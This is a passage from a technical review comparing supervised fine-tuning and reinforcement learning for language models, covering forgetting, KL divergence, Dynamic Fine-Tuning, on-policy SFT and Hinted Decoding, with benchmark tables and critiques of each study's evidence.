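where the reward r is 1 if the answer matches the target exactly and 0 otherwise. SFT therefore acts like RL with a very strict reward and an extra weight of 1/π. If the target is B, the model would sample it only once in ten attempts, and a weight of 10 makes up for its rarity. For A, the weight is 2.

Wu and colleagues argue that this weight makes the gradient excessively large when a target is unlikely. Whether it does depends on how one measures the gradient. A model computes a raw score for each possible output and converts the scores into probabilities. If the target has probability p, the gradient that raises its raw score is 1 − p under SFT and p(1 − p) under a reward for the target alone, without the extra weight.

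| Probability of the target | Pull from SFT | Pull from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

The SFT gradient with respect to the target's logit never exceeds 1, but it is largest for the targets to which the model assigns the lowest probability. A reward hardly affects these targets.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues propose a correction, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies the loss on each target token by the token's current probability:

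L = −E Σ sg(π(yₜ)) log π(yₜ),

where π(yₜ) is the probability of the target's t-th token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The "stop-gradient" sg tells the program to treat the weight as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. The change takes one line of code. Since p × ∇ log p = ∇p, its effect is to raise the probability of each target token instead of the log probability.

In the earlier example, the model gave the three tokens of "It is 11" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. DFT uses these probabilities as weights, whereas SFT gives each token a weight of 1. The derivation concerns whole answers, so it would weight all three tokens by the probability of the whole answer, 0.04. For a solution of several hundred tokens, that weight would be almost zero. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with whole-answer weights, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks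 was 15.8 per cent, against 15.9 before training. With token-by-token weights, it was 31.6 per cent. The theory therefore explains DFT's success only loosely, because the version that follows directly from it didn't improve the model's score.

The main experiments used 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath. The table gives average scores on the five benchmarks in per cent.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
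|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

Training on NuminaMath solutions made Qwen3-14B worse in experiments by Ren and colleagues. DFT may help partly because it gives little weight to poor or unusual solutions, and Wu and colleagues compare it to a method for learning from noisy demonstrations. They also trained the smaller Qwen model for three epochs on better solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. SFT then reached 29.2 per cent and DFT 38.2 per cent. The new data and schedule raised the SFT score by 11 points, nearly as much as the 13.6 points that DFT had gained over SFT on the old data. The gap between the two methods narrowed to 9.0 points.

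The same small model reached 32.0 per cent with GRPO, about the same as with DFT on NuminaMath. DFT and the RL methods also changed token probabilities on the training text in similar ways. SFT mostly raised the probabilities of the least likely tokens. DFT raised the probabilities of some tokens but made others, typically punctuation and words such as "the" and "let", even less likely, and the RL methods did the same to a lesser extent. However, all five benchmarks test mathematics, so these scores show success on new problems of the same kind, not under new rules.

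DFT failed when the targets contained facts that the model didn't know. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into a search engine, the model scored 31.2 per cent before fine-tuning. SFT raised the score to 36.6 per cent and DFT lowered it to 30.1. The model gives low probability to the tokens that state an unknown fact, so DFT gives the least weight to the tokens that carry the new information. RL has a similar limit, because it can't reward an answer that the model never samples.

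### Forgetting in language and robot models

The pull towards unlikely targets could also explain why SFT damages a model's other abilities more than RL does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can in a simulation. They measured forgetting by testing the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, general knowledge and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

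A model that learns little usually forgets little, so comparing one SFT run with one RL run could mislead. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best retention each method achieved at each level of skill on the new task. RL improved the new skill with almost no loss of old ones, while SFT reached similar skill only with a loss of old abilities. This loss was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains came with considerable forgetting. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 showed the same trade-off when they learned chemistry by SFT.

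The source of the SFT targets might explain the result. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics targets and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones, and both may write quite differently from a small Qwen model. Neither a KL penalty nor much smaller steps can explain the result, because RL had no KL penalty in these runs and its learning rates were in the same range as those for SFT.

### A toy task with many right answers

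Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of which method caused it. This required hundreds of runs, too many for RL on a language model, so they built a small task called ParityMNIST. The network takes an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct.

The three-layer network first learned from 500 images of digits and 500 images of clothing. Shenfeld and colleagues then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. RL rewarded any answer with the same parity as the digit shown. SFT trained the network on an arbitrarily chosen correct label, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one.

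SFT again caused more forgetting than RL at the same accuracy on the new task. But when Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned network, the results for both methods fell on a single curve, with an R² of 0.96. A second arbitrary set of labels changed the trade-off between learning and forgetting but did not change the curve. They measured the divergence on the new task, so a developer could use it without data from old tasks. The fit was weaker in the language models, with an R² of 0.71, which they attribute to noise in their estimates.

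Other measures of change predicted forgetting less well in the toy task:

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(original ‖ fine-tuned) | 0.96 |
| KL(fine-tuned ‖ original) | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, scaled by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
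| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights, summed | 0.34 |

In the toy task, some networks' weights changed a great deal without forgetting, while other networks forgot after small changes. Shenfeld and colleagues write that no other measure came close to the KL divergence they used first, but reversing its order lowered R² only from 0.96 to 0.93. The task therefore shows that distance between outputs predicts forgetting better than distance between weights, but it gives little evidence about which order of KL is better.

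They also examined a claim that RL forgets less because it changes only a few of the weights. The changes appeared sparse because the 16-bit number format was too coarse to record small ones. With 32-bit numbers, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed the same.

KL could correlate with forgetting without causing it. As a further test, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated, for each image, the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the original network's output, and drew the SFT labels from it. A network trained on these labels forgot even less than one trained with RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network also matched RL, and other researchers have tried the same with language models. In the toy task, then, the harm came from arbitrary labels and not from the form of the supervised loss.

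### The closest policy that is always right

Shenfeld and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why RL stays near its starting point. Let π₀ be the starting model, and let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under certain conditions, policy gradient training converges to

π† = the policy π with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀),

among all policies that are always correct and that the model can represent.

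The proof repeats two steps. The first samples answers from the current model and discards the wrong ones, which leaves the distribution closest to the current model among all those that contain only correct answers. The second trains the model towards that distribution.

In the example, discarding C and D leaves A and B with 0.5 and 0.1. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become 0.83 and 0.17. The distance from the base model is

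KL = 0.83 log (0.83 ÷ 0.5) + 0.17 log (0.17 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.51.

A model that always answers B is just as accurate, but its distance from the base model is log (1 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 2.30. SFT with B as its only target trains the model towards that policy. If the data set contained A instead, the distance would be log (1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.69. SFT therefore moves a model far from its base only when the targets are answers that the base model would rarely give.

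The theorem is about minimising KL(π ‖ π₀), whereas the forgetting law uses KL(π₀ ‖ π). The latter is infinite for all three of these policies, because the base model sometimes answers C and they never do. In practice a trained model leaves a little probability on every answer, so the last column below assumes that each answer the policy has dropped keeps a probability of 0.01.

| Final policy | KL(π ‖ π₀) | KL(π₀ ‖ π), with 0.01 left on each dropped answer |
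|---|---|---|
| A 0.83, B 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Always A | 0.69 | 1.15 |
| Always B | 2.30 | 2.98 |

Both orders rank the policies the same way here. However, a neural network can't represent every possible distribution, so the closest policy in one order may not be the closest in the other.

The theorem also needs assumptions that real training doesn't meet. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally belong to the family of models it covers. It also assumes that each round of training moves the model almost all the way to the filtered distribution, but ordinary RL takes small steps, which favour whichever correct answer is already more likely. If training adjusts the raw scores directly, the upward push on a correct answer's score is the answer's probability multiplied by the current failure rate. At the start this is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for A and 0.1 × 0.4 =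 0.04 for B. Both scores would have to rise by the same amount to keep A five times as likely as B. Instead, A's score rises faster, and by the time the model is right 93 per cent of the time, A is about 17 times as likely as B. The policy drifts towards always answering A, which is at a distance of 0.69 rather than the minimum of 0.51. The general idea still holds, because 0.69 is far closer than 2.30.

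RL with a KL penalty does aim at the reweighted base model. Lambert derives the best policy for a penalty of strength β:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β).

With β at 0.2, each correct answer's probability grows by a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148 before rescaling. A and B end at 0.830 and 0.166, and C and D at 0.003 and 0.001. A remains exactly five times as likely as B.

Lambert also shows that RL with this penalty minimises KL(π ‖ π*), while SFT minimises KL(data ‖ π), which grows large if the model gives a low probability to any answer in the data. SFT therefore forces the model to cover everything in its target, but the target contains only the new data, so covering it need not preserve the model's old behaviour. Lambert reports a 2025 explanation by Chen and colleagues, who picture the old and new behaviour as separate peaks in the model's distribution. In this picture, SFT stretches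 the distribution to cover the new data and draws probability away from the old peak, while RL shifts the new peak towards higher reward and can leave the old one unchanged.

### Negative examples and skipped updates

RL differs from SFT in pushing wrong answers down as well as in training on the model's own answers. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives on the chemistry questions:

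| Source of the answers | Learns only from right answers | Also pushes wrong answers down |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce gives a correct answer a coefficient of 1 and a wrong one a coefficient of 0, so it amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, freshly sampled at every step. SimPO widens the gap between the probabilities of a right answer and a wrong one. 1–0 Reinforce preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, which both train on the model's own answers, also reached the same accuracy as SFT and SimPO with a smaller KL divergence.

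Theory predicts this result for the on-policy pair. Subtracting the average reward from every reward, which creates the negative coefficients, makes the updates less noisy but leaves their average direction unchanged. When correct answers become more probable, wrong ones must become less probable anyway, because probabilities add up to 1. The SimPO result is less conclusive because its wrong answers came from an outside model, and lowering the probability of an answer that the trained model would hardly ever give may do little. The test therefore shows that RL can preserve old abilities without negative examples, but it does not show that a model's own mistakes would be useless in supervised training.

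Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, an early version of the paper credited negative examples. The June 2026 version gives another reason, that RL skips the update whenever all the rollouts for a question earn the same reward. SFT trains the model towards the target even when the model already knows the answer or has no prospect of finding it.

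Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on seven visual question-answering tasks in sequence, using either SFT or GRPO. Accuracy on the science task fell from 95.2 to 76.1 per cent by the end of training with SFT, and from 95.6 to 93.0 per cent with GRPO. Across all seven tasks, accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, the broad academic test, the base model scored 47.5 per cent with chain-of-thought prompts, compared with 30.6 per cent for the SFT model and 48.3 per cent for the GRPO model.

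The model also learned less from RL on one task, answering questions about medical images, where SFT raised accuracy from 21.8 to 62.2 per cent and GRPO raised it only to 41.3 per cent. The learning rate for RL was a tenth of the one for SFT. Some RL algorithms also protected the model less well than others. After training with ReMax, it scored 35.4 per cent on the same MMLU-Pro test.

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO lowered the average final accuracy on the seven tasks only from 60.0 to 59.5 per cent, and removing the chain of thought left it at 59.4. Lai and colleagues conclude that neither the penalty nor the chain of thought is the main cause of RL's stability. Without the penalty, however, training on the last three tasks was unstable and needed several restarts. Accuracy on a test of whether the model reports objects that are not in a picture also fell, from 86.6 per cent for the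 base model to 74.2 with chain-of-thought prompts.

There is less evidence for skipped updates. Training only on questions that the base model never solved brought early gains and then a decline, while easier questions gave steady progress, but this experiment didn't measure forgetting. Lai and colleagues also removed, before each task, the questions on which the model's rollouts earned almost no reward. The average loss on earlier tasks grew from 2.3 to 4.5 points and final accuracy dropped to 57.5 per cent, which suggests that these questions contributed more than noise. They describe their explanation as empirical and not proven.

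The results for 1–0 Reinforce are also some evidence against the skipped-update explanation. This method updates the model even when every rollout is correct, yet models trained with it forgot about as little as those trained with GRPO. Skipped updates may still reduce forgetting in practice, since they are one way to make a model change less. The evidence that on-policy answers reduce forgetting is stronger, because Shenfeld and colleagues directly varied where the answers came from, though on only one language task.

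### Features inside the trained models

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines the models' internals to look for the difference. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the mathematics problems of Huan and colleagues, using either RL (GRPO) or SFT on solutions by Qwen3-32B. On five sets of science, medical and common-sense questions, RL raised nine of the ten scores and SFT lowered nine. The largest change was on CommonsenseQA, where Qwen2.5-7B fell from 77.6 to 30.1 per cent after SFT and scored 76.1 after RL.

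To compare the models' internal states, Shi and colleagues used a sparse crosscoder. This is a separate network that describes the activity of several models in terms of one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at any token. For each feature, it learns how much the feature contributes to each model's activity. They scored every feature as

contribution to the fine-tuned model ÷ (contribution to the base model + contribution to the fine-tuned model).

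A score of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and a score near 1 means that the fine-tuned model uses it almost exclusively. Most features scored close to 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT produced many features above 0.8 and a number near 0, which the base model used but the SFT model largely did not. RL produced few at either extreme. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

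This agrees with the idea that RL changes a model less, but the SFT learning rate was 50 times the RL learning rate. Larger steps could have produced some or all of the new features, whatever the training signal.

Shi and colleagues also report that SFT's distinctive features stabilise early in training, while RL's keep changing until late. However, they trained a new crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they warn elsewhere in the paper that features from separately trained crosscoders don't correspond to one another. If few RL features are distinctive, the differences among the 50 highest-ranked ones may also be little more than noise.

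They then searched for features that cause RL to generalise. For each of the five question sets, they took the questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model didn't, and looked for features that were more active in the RL model at the last token. Fifty features in Qwen3-4B and sixteen in Qwen2.5-7B met this criterion on all five sets. Switching them off made the RL models fail 14 to 46 per cent of these questions. Forcing them to a high value in the base models made those models answer 12.5 to 56 per cent of them correctly. The features also had effects on two question sets not used in the search.

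The size of these effects is hard to interpret because Shi and colleagues scored the interventions only on questions that the RL model had answered correctly and the base model hadn't. On these questions the RL model starts at 100 per cent and can only get worse, while the base model starts at zero and can only improve, so almost any change to the model that alters some answers would appear to confirm the theory. On LogiQA, one of the two new sets, forcing the features on gave the base models 23 and 24 per cent, about the same as guessing among four options. Some other gains were clearly above chance, such as 56 per cent on the SciQ science questions. A comparison with randomly chosen features, scored on all the questions, would show how much of the effect is specific to these features.

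### Old abilities and new rules

Shenfeld and colleagues measured whether a model kept its old abilities, not whether it succeeded under a changed rule. Staying close to the starting model helps under a new rule if the starting model could already follow that rule. This was the case for text navigation in Chu and colleagues' experiments, where further SFT destroyed an ability that a method that changed the model less would have kept. It was also the case for Sokoban, where Lin and colleagues preserved part of Llama's ability to use renamed moves by penalising weight changes.

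However, closeness to the starting model can't explain improvement, because the closest model is the starting model. Chu and colleagues found that RL did better than the shared checkpoint in both text navigation and the red-card test. Ren and colleagues found that SFT on long reasoning drastically changed Qwen3-14B's answers but still improved its science scores.

The recovery that Jin and colleagues observed is also hard to explain if RL only keeps the model near its starting point. RL started from a damaged SFT checkpoint and undid much of the damage, so it must have strengthened something that was useful under both rules.

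One candidate is the ability to notice a wrong answer and try again. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers, using either RL or SFT on examples that included checking and retrying. They tested it on multiplying three-digit numbers by numbers of various lengths, with 100 problems for each length. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

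| Training | 3 × 4 digits | 3 × 5 | 3 × 6 | 3 × 7 | 3 × 8 | 3 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with retries | 92 | 94 | 49 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| RL | 91 | 92 | 90 | 72 | 53 | 34 |

Both models nearly always accepted their correct answers. The RL model also rejected 40 to 60 per cent of its wrong ones, even on the longest numbers, while the SFT model's rejection rate fell towards zero. If p is the chance that an attempt is right and q is the chance of rejecting a wrong one, and the model accepts every right answer, its final accuracy is

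p ÷ (1 − (1 − p) × q).

If p is 0.2 and q is 0.5, accuracy is 0.2 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.33, so retrying can raise success from 20 to 33 per cent without making any single attempt more likely to succeed.

Zhao and colleagues attribute most of RL's advantage to decisions about whether to retry. They argue that a reward credits the decision and the calculation equally, while in SFT the hundreds of calculation tokens outweigh the few that express the decision. But an RL update also sums contributions from every token, so the number of tokens alone doesn't distinguish the two methods.

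Their own figures also show that rejecting wrong answers leaves much of RL's advantage unexplained. The SFT model scored 49 per cent on three-digit by six-digit problems. If it rarely rejected an answer there, about 49 per cent of its first attempts must have been right. Rejecting half of its wrong answers would then have raised its accuracy to about 66 per cent, well short of RL's 90 per cent. On the longest numbers, the SFT model solved no problems, and rejecting answers can't help a model whose attempts are never right. RL must therefore also have made individual attempts more reliable on unfamiliar lengths.

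## Supervised training on the data that reward training produces

If RL generalises better mainly because it trains on different answers, SFT on similar answers should generalise about as well. Hou and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, and later with Qwen3-8B-Base, on 17,391 mathematics problems from the public DAPO collection. They ran GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty, then tested the model on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve general reasoning tasks. RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 42.7 to 50.9 in mathematics and from 33.8 to 43.8 on the general tasks. In the rest of the study, they looked for SFT data that would bring the model to the same general score.

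### One correct answer per problem

Hou and colleagues first ran SFT on one correct answer per problem, taken either from a larger and stronger teacher, Qwen3-14B, or from the model they had just trained by RL. They sampled up to 128 answers to each problem and kept one correct answer if they found any, which gave 15,607 examples from the teacher and 14,512 from the RL-trained model. They also mixed the two sources in five proportions.

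In mathematics, all the SFT models came close to RL, with averages between 48.8 and 51.9. Their scores differed more on the general tasks. The last column of the table leaves out MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+.

| Training | MMLU-Pro | Average, twelve tasks | Average, ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.2 | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 45.7 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's answers only | 19.4 | 38.7 | 43.2 |
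| SFT, 90% RL-trained model, 10% teacher | 17.9 | 38.7 | 43.1 |
| SFT, 70% and 30% | 21.3 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT, 50% and 50% | 3.8 | 35.4 | 41.9 |
| SFT, 30% and 70% | 0.7 | 36.3 | 43.3 |
| SFT, 10% and 90% | 1.2 | 36.7 | 43.8 |
| SFT, teacher's answers only | 1.1 | 34.9 | 41.7 |

Hou and colleagues conclude from the twelve-task averages that answers from a model close to the one being trained can work better than answers from a stronger model, and that moderate variety helps further. The 70/30 mixture did best but was still 3.6 points behind RL.

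Much of this pattern depends on MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+. Questions in MMLU-Pro have up to ten options, so a model that picked letters at random would score about 10 per cent. A score of 1.1 therefore can't measure reasoning, and the grading program probably found no usable answer in most of the responses. The base model's scores of 9.2 on MMLU-Pro and 10.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, another of the twelve tasks, are doubtful too. *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 26.6 and 51.1 per cent for the same Qwen2.5-7B, tested with a different set-up.

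Without the two benchmarks, RL's lead over the 70/30 mixture shrinks to a quarter of a point, and its lead over training on the teacher's answers falls from 8.8 points to 3.0. The advantage of training on answers from a similar model also becomes hard to see, since the mixture with 90 per cent teacher data comes second among the SFT models.

RL's gain is just as uneven. MMLU-Pro, MMLU-Pro+, BIG-Bench Hard and the planning test ACPBench account for 88 per cent of it. On the other eight tasks, RL raised the average by only 1.7 points. RL may have partly trained the model to finish its answers in a form that a program can read.

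### Matching the number of rollouts

RL had used far more data than this, so Hou and colleagues built larger SFT data sets, each matching RL in a different respect.

| What SFT matches | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Problems that RL solved at least once | About 10,000 |
| Correct rollouts during RL | 39,623 |
| All rollouts during RL, right and wrong | 138,264 |

Training on the smallest set gave better results on the general tasks than training on the original 14,000 to 16,000 examples. Hou and colleagues suggest that learning from problems a model couldn't solve during RL may harm the model. Matching the number of correct rollouts brought SFT to just below RL, and adding 98,641 wrong rollouts brought it level. The next table compares the general averages at the smallest and largest budgets.

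| Source of the SFT answers | One correct answer per problem | All rollouts matched |
|---|---|---|
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% teacher | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Teacher | 34.9 | 36.7 |

RL scored 43.8, and SFT on the RL-trained model's rollouts matched it. The 90/10 mixture scored 0.6 points higher, and Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise better than RL. But each average has a standard error of about 0.4, so a gap of 0.6 could easily be chance. The standard errors also exclude variation between training runs, and 90/10 was the best of several mixtures. With Qwen3-8B-Base, RL scored 42.5, SFT on the RL-trained model's rollouts scored 42.1, and the best mixture scored 42.6. That mixture was half and half. The best proportion therefore differed in all three experiments, and none of them gives a general recipe. It is safer to conclude that SFT did about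 as well as RL in both models.

Hou and colleagues report scores on individual tasks only for the small data sets, so it is unclear how much of the rise in the average score from 38.7 to 43.7 came from the form of the answers. If the larger data set had raised the MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ scores to RL's level and changed no others, the average would have risen by 3.7 points, about three quarters of the actual gain.

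The teacher's low score at the largest budget should also be interpreted with caution, because the data set over-represents the teacher's failures. Wrong answers make up 71 per cent of the set because their number had to match that in the RL data. A strong model would normally produce far fewer.

Using more data also means training for longer, so Hou and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They trained for three epochs on the correct rollouts alone, which takes nearly as much computation as one epoch on everything, and they repeated smaller samples of rollouts two, four or eight times. General performance was lower in every case, so different rollouts helped more than repeated ones. Ren and colleagues found the opposite with long chains of thought, whose style was new to the model and may take several passes to learn. Answers from an RL-trained version of the same model are close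 to what the model would write itself, so it may have little left to learn from a second pass.

### Rare methods of solution

Hou and colleagues think larger data sets help because they contain more ways of solving problems. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each rollout and merged the labels into 138 methods, such as modular arithmetic, proof by contradiction, symmetry and unit conversion. A few were very common and many were rare. The RL rollouts covered 137. The SFT data from the RL-trained model covered 132 with eight answers per problem and 101 with one.

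A method counts as covered if it appears at least 100 times, so coverage rises with the size of the set even if the mix of methods stays the same. A method that appears 20 times in the small set would appear about 160 times in one eight times as large. The figures therefore can't show that the larger set is more varied in proportion to its size.

In a second experiment, Hou and colleagues compared SFT on ordinary data from the RL-trained model with SFT on rollouts that used only the common methods. They then counted how often each resulting model used rare methods on two general benchmarks.

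| Benchmark | Common methods only: uses (correct) | Ordinary data: uses (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 455 (40) | 550 (108) |
| MMLU-Pro+ | 431 (21) | 589 (84) |

So training on rare methods makes a model use them more, even outside mathematics. Hou and colleagues also say that coverage causes generalisation, but they don't report whether the models' overall accuracy differed. The rare methods don't look especially successful, either. With ordinary data, 20 per cent of the answers that used them were correct on MMLU-Pro and 14 per cent on MMLU-Pro+, close to the overall scores, 19.4 and 13.8, of the model trained on one such answer per problem.

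### A theorem about a one-layer transformer

To explain why coverage might matter, Hou and colleagues analyse a much simpler model. Each question has K correct answers, and each answer has its own cue, a token in the prompt that points to it. Training prompts contain a random mixture of cues and filler words. The model is a single attention layer, which assigns a weight to each token. The link between each cue and its answer is built in, so the model only has to learn which tokens to attend to. In the SFT data, one answer to each question is common and the others are rare. SFT and RL each take one large gradient step. The model is then tested on OOD prompts that contain only one cue, so only one answer is correct.

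Both methods learn the training task, with an error of at most (log K) ÷ K. Under the OOD prompts they can differ:

- RL's error is at most of the order of 1 ÷ K³, whichever cue appears.
- SFT does equally well if the required answer made up at least 1 ÷ log K of the training answers to that question.
- SFT is right at most half the time if the required answer made up no more than 1 ÷ K of them.

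With K = 1,000, and ignoring constants, the two thresholds are about 14 per cent and 0.1 per cent. The theorem doesn't cover shares between them.

This supports the idea that SFT fails on methods it has hardly seen, but it doesn't prove that enough data makes SFT equal to RL. The shares of the answers to one question add up to 1, so at most log K of them, or six of the 1,000 in this example, can reach the upper threshold. The thresholds also apply to shares rather than numbers of examples, and a larger sample from the same source has the same shares on average. More answers per problem can still help, because eight answers may show several methods while a single answer shows one.

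RL's perfect coverage follows largely from the assumptions. The model starts with equal attention to every cue, and RL maximises the exact probability of a correct answer, so it can't miss a rare cue. A real base model is already more likely to use some methods than others, and RL can reward only answers that the model samples.

### Supervised training on fresh samples

Hou and colleagues collected their data once, before SFT began. Other methods let the model produce new training answers as it improves, keep the correct ones and run SFT on those. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as earlier examples.

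There is a mathematical reason to expect such training to resemble RL. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets it out, following work by Qin and Springenberg. Let π₀ be the model that produced the answers, and let the reward r be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward of a new model π can be written as an average over the old model's answers:

J = E [(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)) × r(y)], with y sampled from π₀.

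For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Therefore

J ≥ E [r(y) × (1 + log π(y) − log π₀(y))].

Training can change only one part of the right-hand side, the average of r(y) log π(y), which is the SFT objective on correct answers. SFT on filtered answers therefore raises a lower bound on the quantity that RL maximises.

In the earlier example, the base model gives the correct answers A and B probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. Before training, J and its bound are both 0.6. SFT on the correct answers pushes the probabilities towards 0.83 for A and 0.17 for B. At those values J is 1 but the bound is only about 0.91, so the SFT objective now tracks the reward less closely. Drawing new samples from the current model would make the bound equal to J again.

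Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, sample new answers from the model at every training step. They start from GRPO and remove the KL penalty, the division by the standard deviation and the subtraction of the mean reward. An answer earns 1 if it is correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens, and 0 otherwise. With these changes, the method reduces to SFT on the model's own successful answers, as in the 1–0 Reinforce objective that Shenfeld and colleagues tested.

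They aimed to shorten the reasoning of two small Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and that could already reason well. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five mathematics benchmarks and average answer length in tokens. ThinkPrune, LASER and L1 are RL methods for the same purpose.

| Training | Accuracy, 1.5B | Length, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B | Length, 7B |
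|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 | 10,178 | 73.3 | 8,199 |
| On-policy SFT | 59.9 | 2,186 | 72.8 | 2,454 |
| ThinkPrune | 56.8 | 2,806 | 69.7 | 4,188 |
| LASER | 59.8 | 4,909 | 72.8 | 3,660 |
| L1 | 57.8 | 2,268 | 67.3 | 2,356 |

ThinkPrune is the closest comparison because it also rewards only correct answers within a length limit. On-policy SFT produced shorter answers than ThinkPrune and was about three points more accurate at both sizes. Negative examples were therefore unnecessary for this task. All five benchmarks test mathematics, so the results don't show how well the method transfers to other subjects.

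Zhao and colleagues also tried a version that refreshed its data less often. In each of seven rounds, it collected as many questions as the main method would use in 50 steps, then trained on the filtered answers for one epoch. Answers became only a little shorter, and accuracy dropped substantially. They conclude that the main method works mainly because its data are fresh.

Constant resampling isn't always necessary, since Hou and colleagues matched RL with a fixed data set. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that takes new samples only once every S steps, for a simple problem with K possible actions and one best action. The method always finds the best action eventually, whatever the value of S. If the best action starts with a small probability x, constant resampling can be slower. It then takes at least the order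 of 1 ÷ xᴷ⁻¹ steps to escape from worse actions, whereas with a suitable S the method takes about (1 ÷ x) × log(1 ÷ x). With three actions and x = 0.01, that is roughly 10,000 steps against 460, up to constants. The analysis shows that a model can learn from stale data, but it assumes unlimited samples at each step and far fewer choices than a language model has.

### Rewriting the data or reweighting the loss

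Sampling solutions from the model works only if the model sometimes succeeds. For problems it fails, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, rewrite an existing solution in words the model would be likely to choose. Their method, Hinted Decoding, runs two copies of the model at once. One receives only the problem, and the other also receives the reference solution. When the copy with the solution is confident, its prediction determines the next token. The other copy has more influence when that confidence is low, which often means that the choice affects only style. After the reasoning is finished, the model writes its final answer without the reference solution, so faulty reasoning should lead to a wrong answer that a program can discard.

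They also propose a new loss, IDFT, which gives less weight to tokens that are out of character for the model. For each target token they compute

φ = log p(token) + H,

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.01. If the model finds 100 tokens equally likely, H is 4.61 and φ is 0, so the token is no surprise. If the model gives another token 0.99, H is 0.06 and φ is about −4.5. IDFT almost ignores the token in the second case. DFT, the earlier method of Wu and colleagues, would give it a weight of 0.01 in both.

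Zhang and colleagues trained several models on mathematics problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and searched for the best learning rate for each method. The table shows percentage scores for Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version on competition mathematics and two general benchmarks. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers.

| Training | Base: mathematics | Base: general | Instruct: mathematics | Instruct: general |
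|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 48.3 | 33.5 | 61.8 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 23.9 | 52.1 | 30.1 | 59.9 |
| DFT on the same solutions | 17.1 | 51.9 | 30.2 | 56.1 |
| SFT on the model's own answers, best of 16 | 23.6 | 47.4 | 34.2 | 60.4 |
| DPO, 16 answers per problem | 22.4 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 59.8 |
| SFT with Hinted Decoding | 25.5 | 52.9 | 36.6 | 60.3 |
| IDFT with Hinted Decoding | 27.4 | 53.3 | 36.2 | 60.4 |

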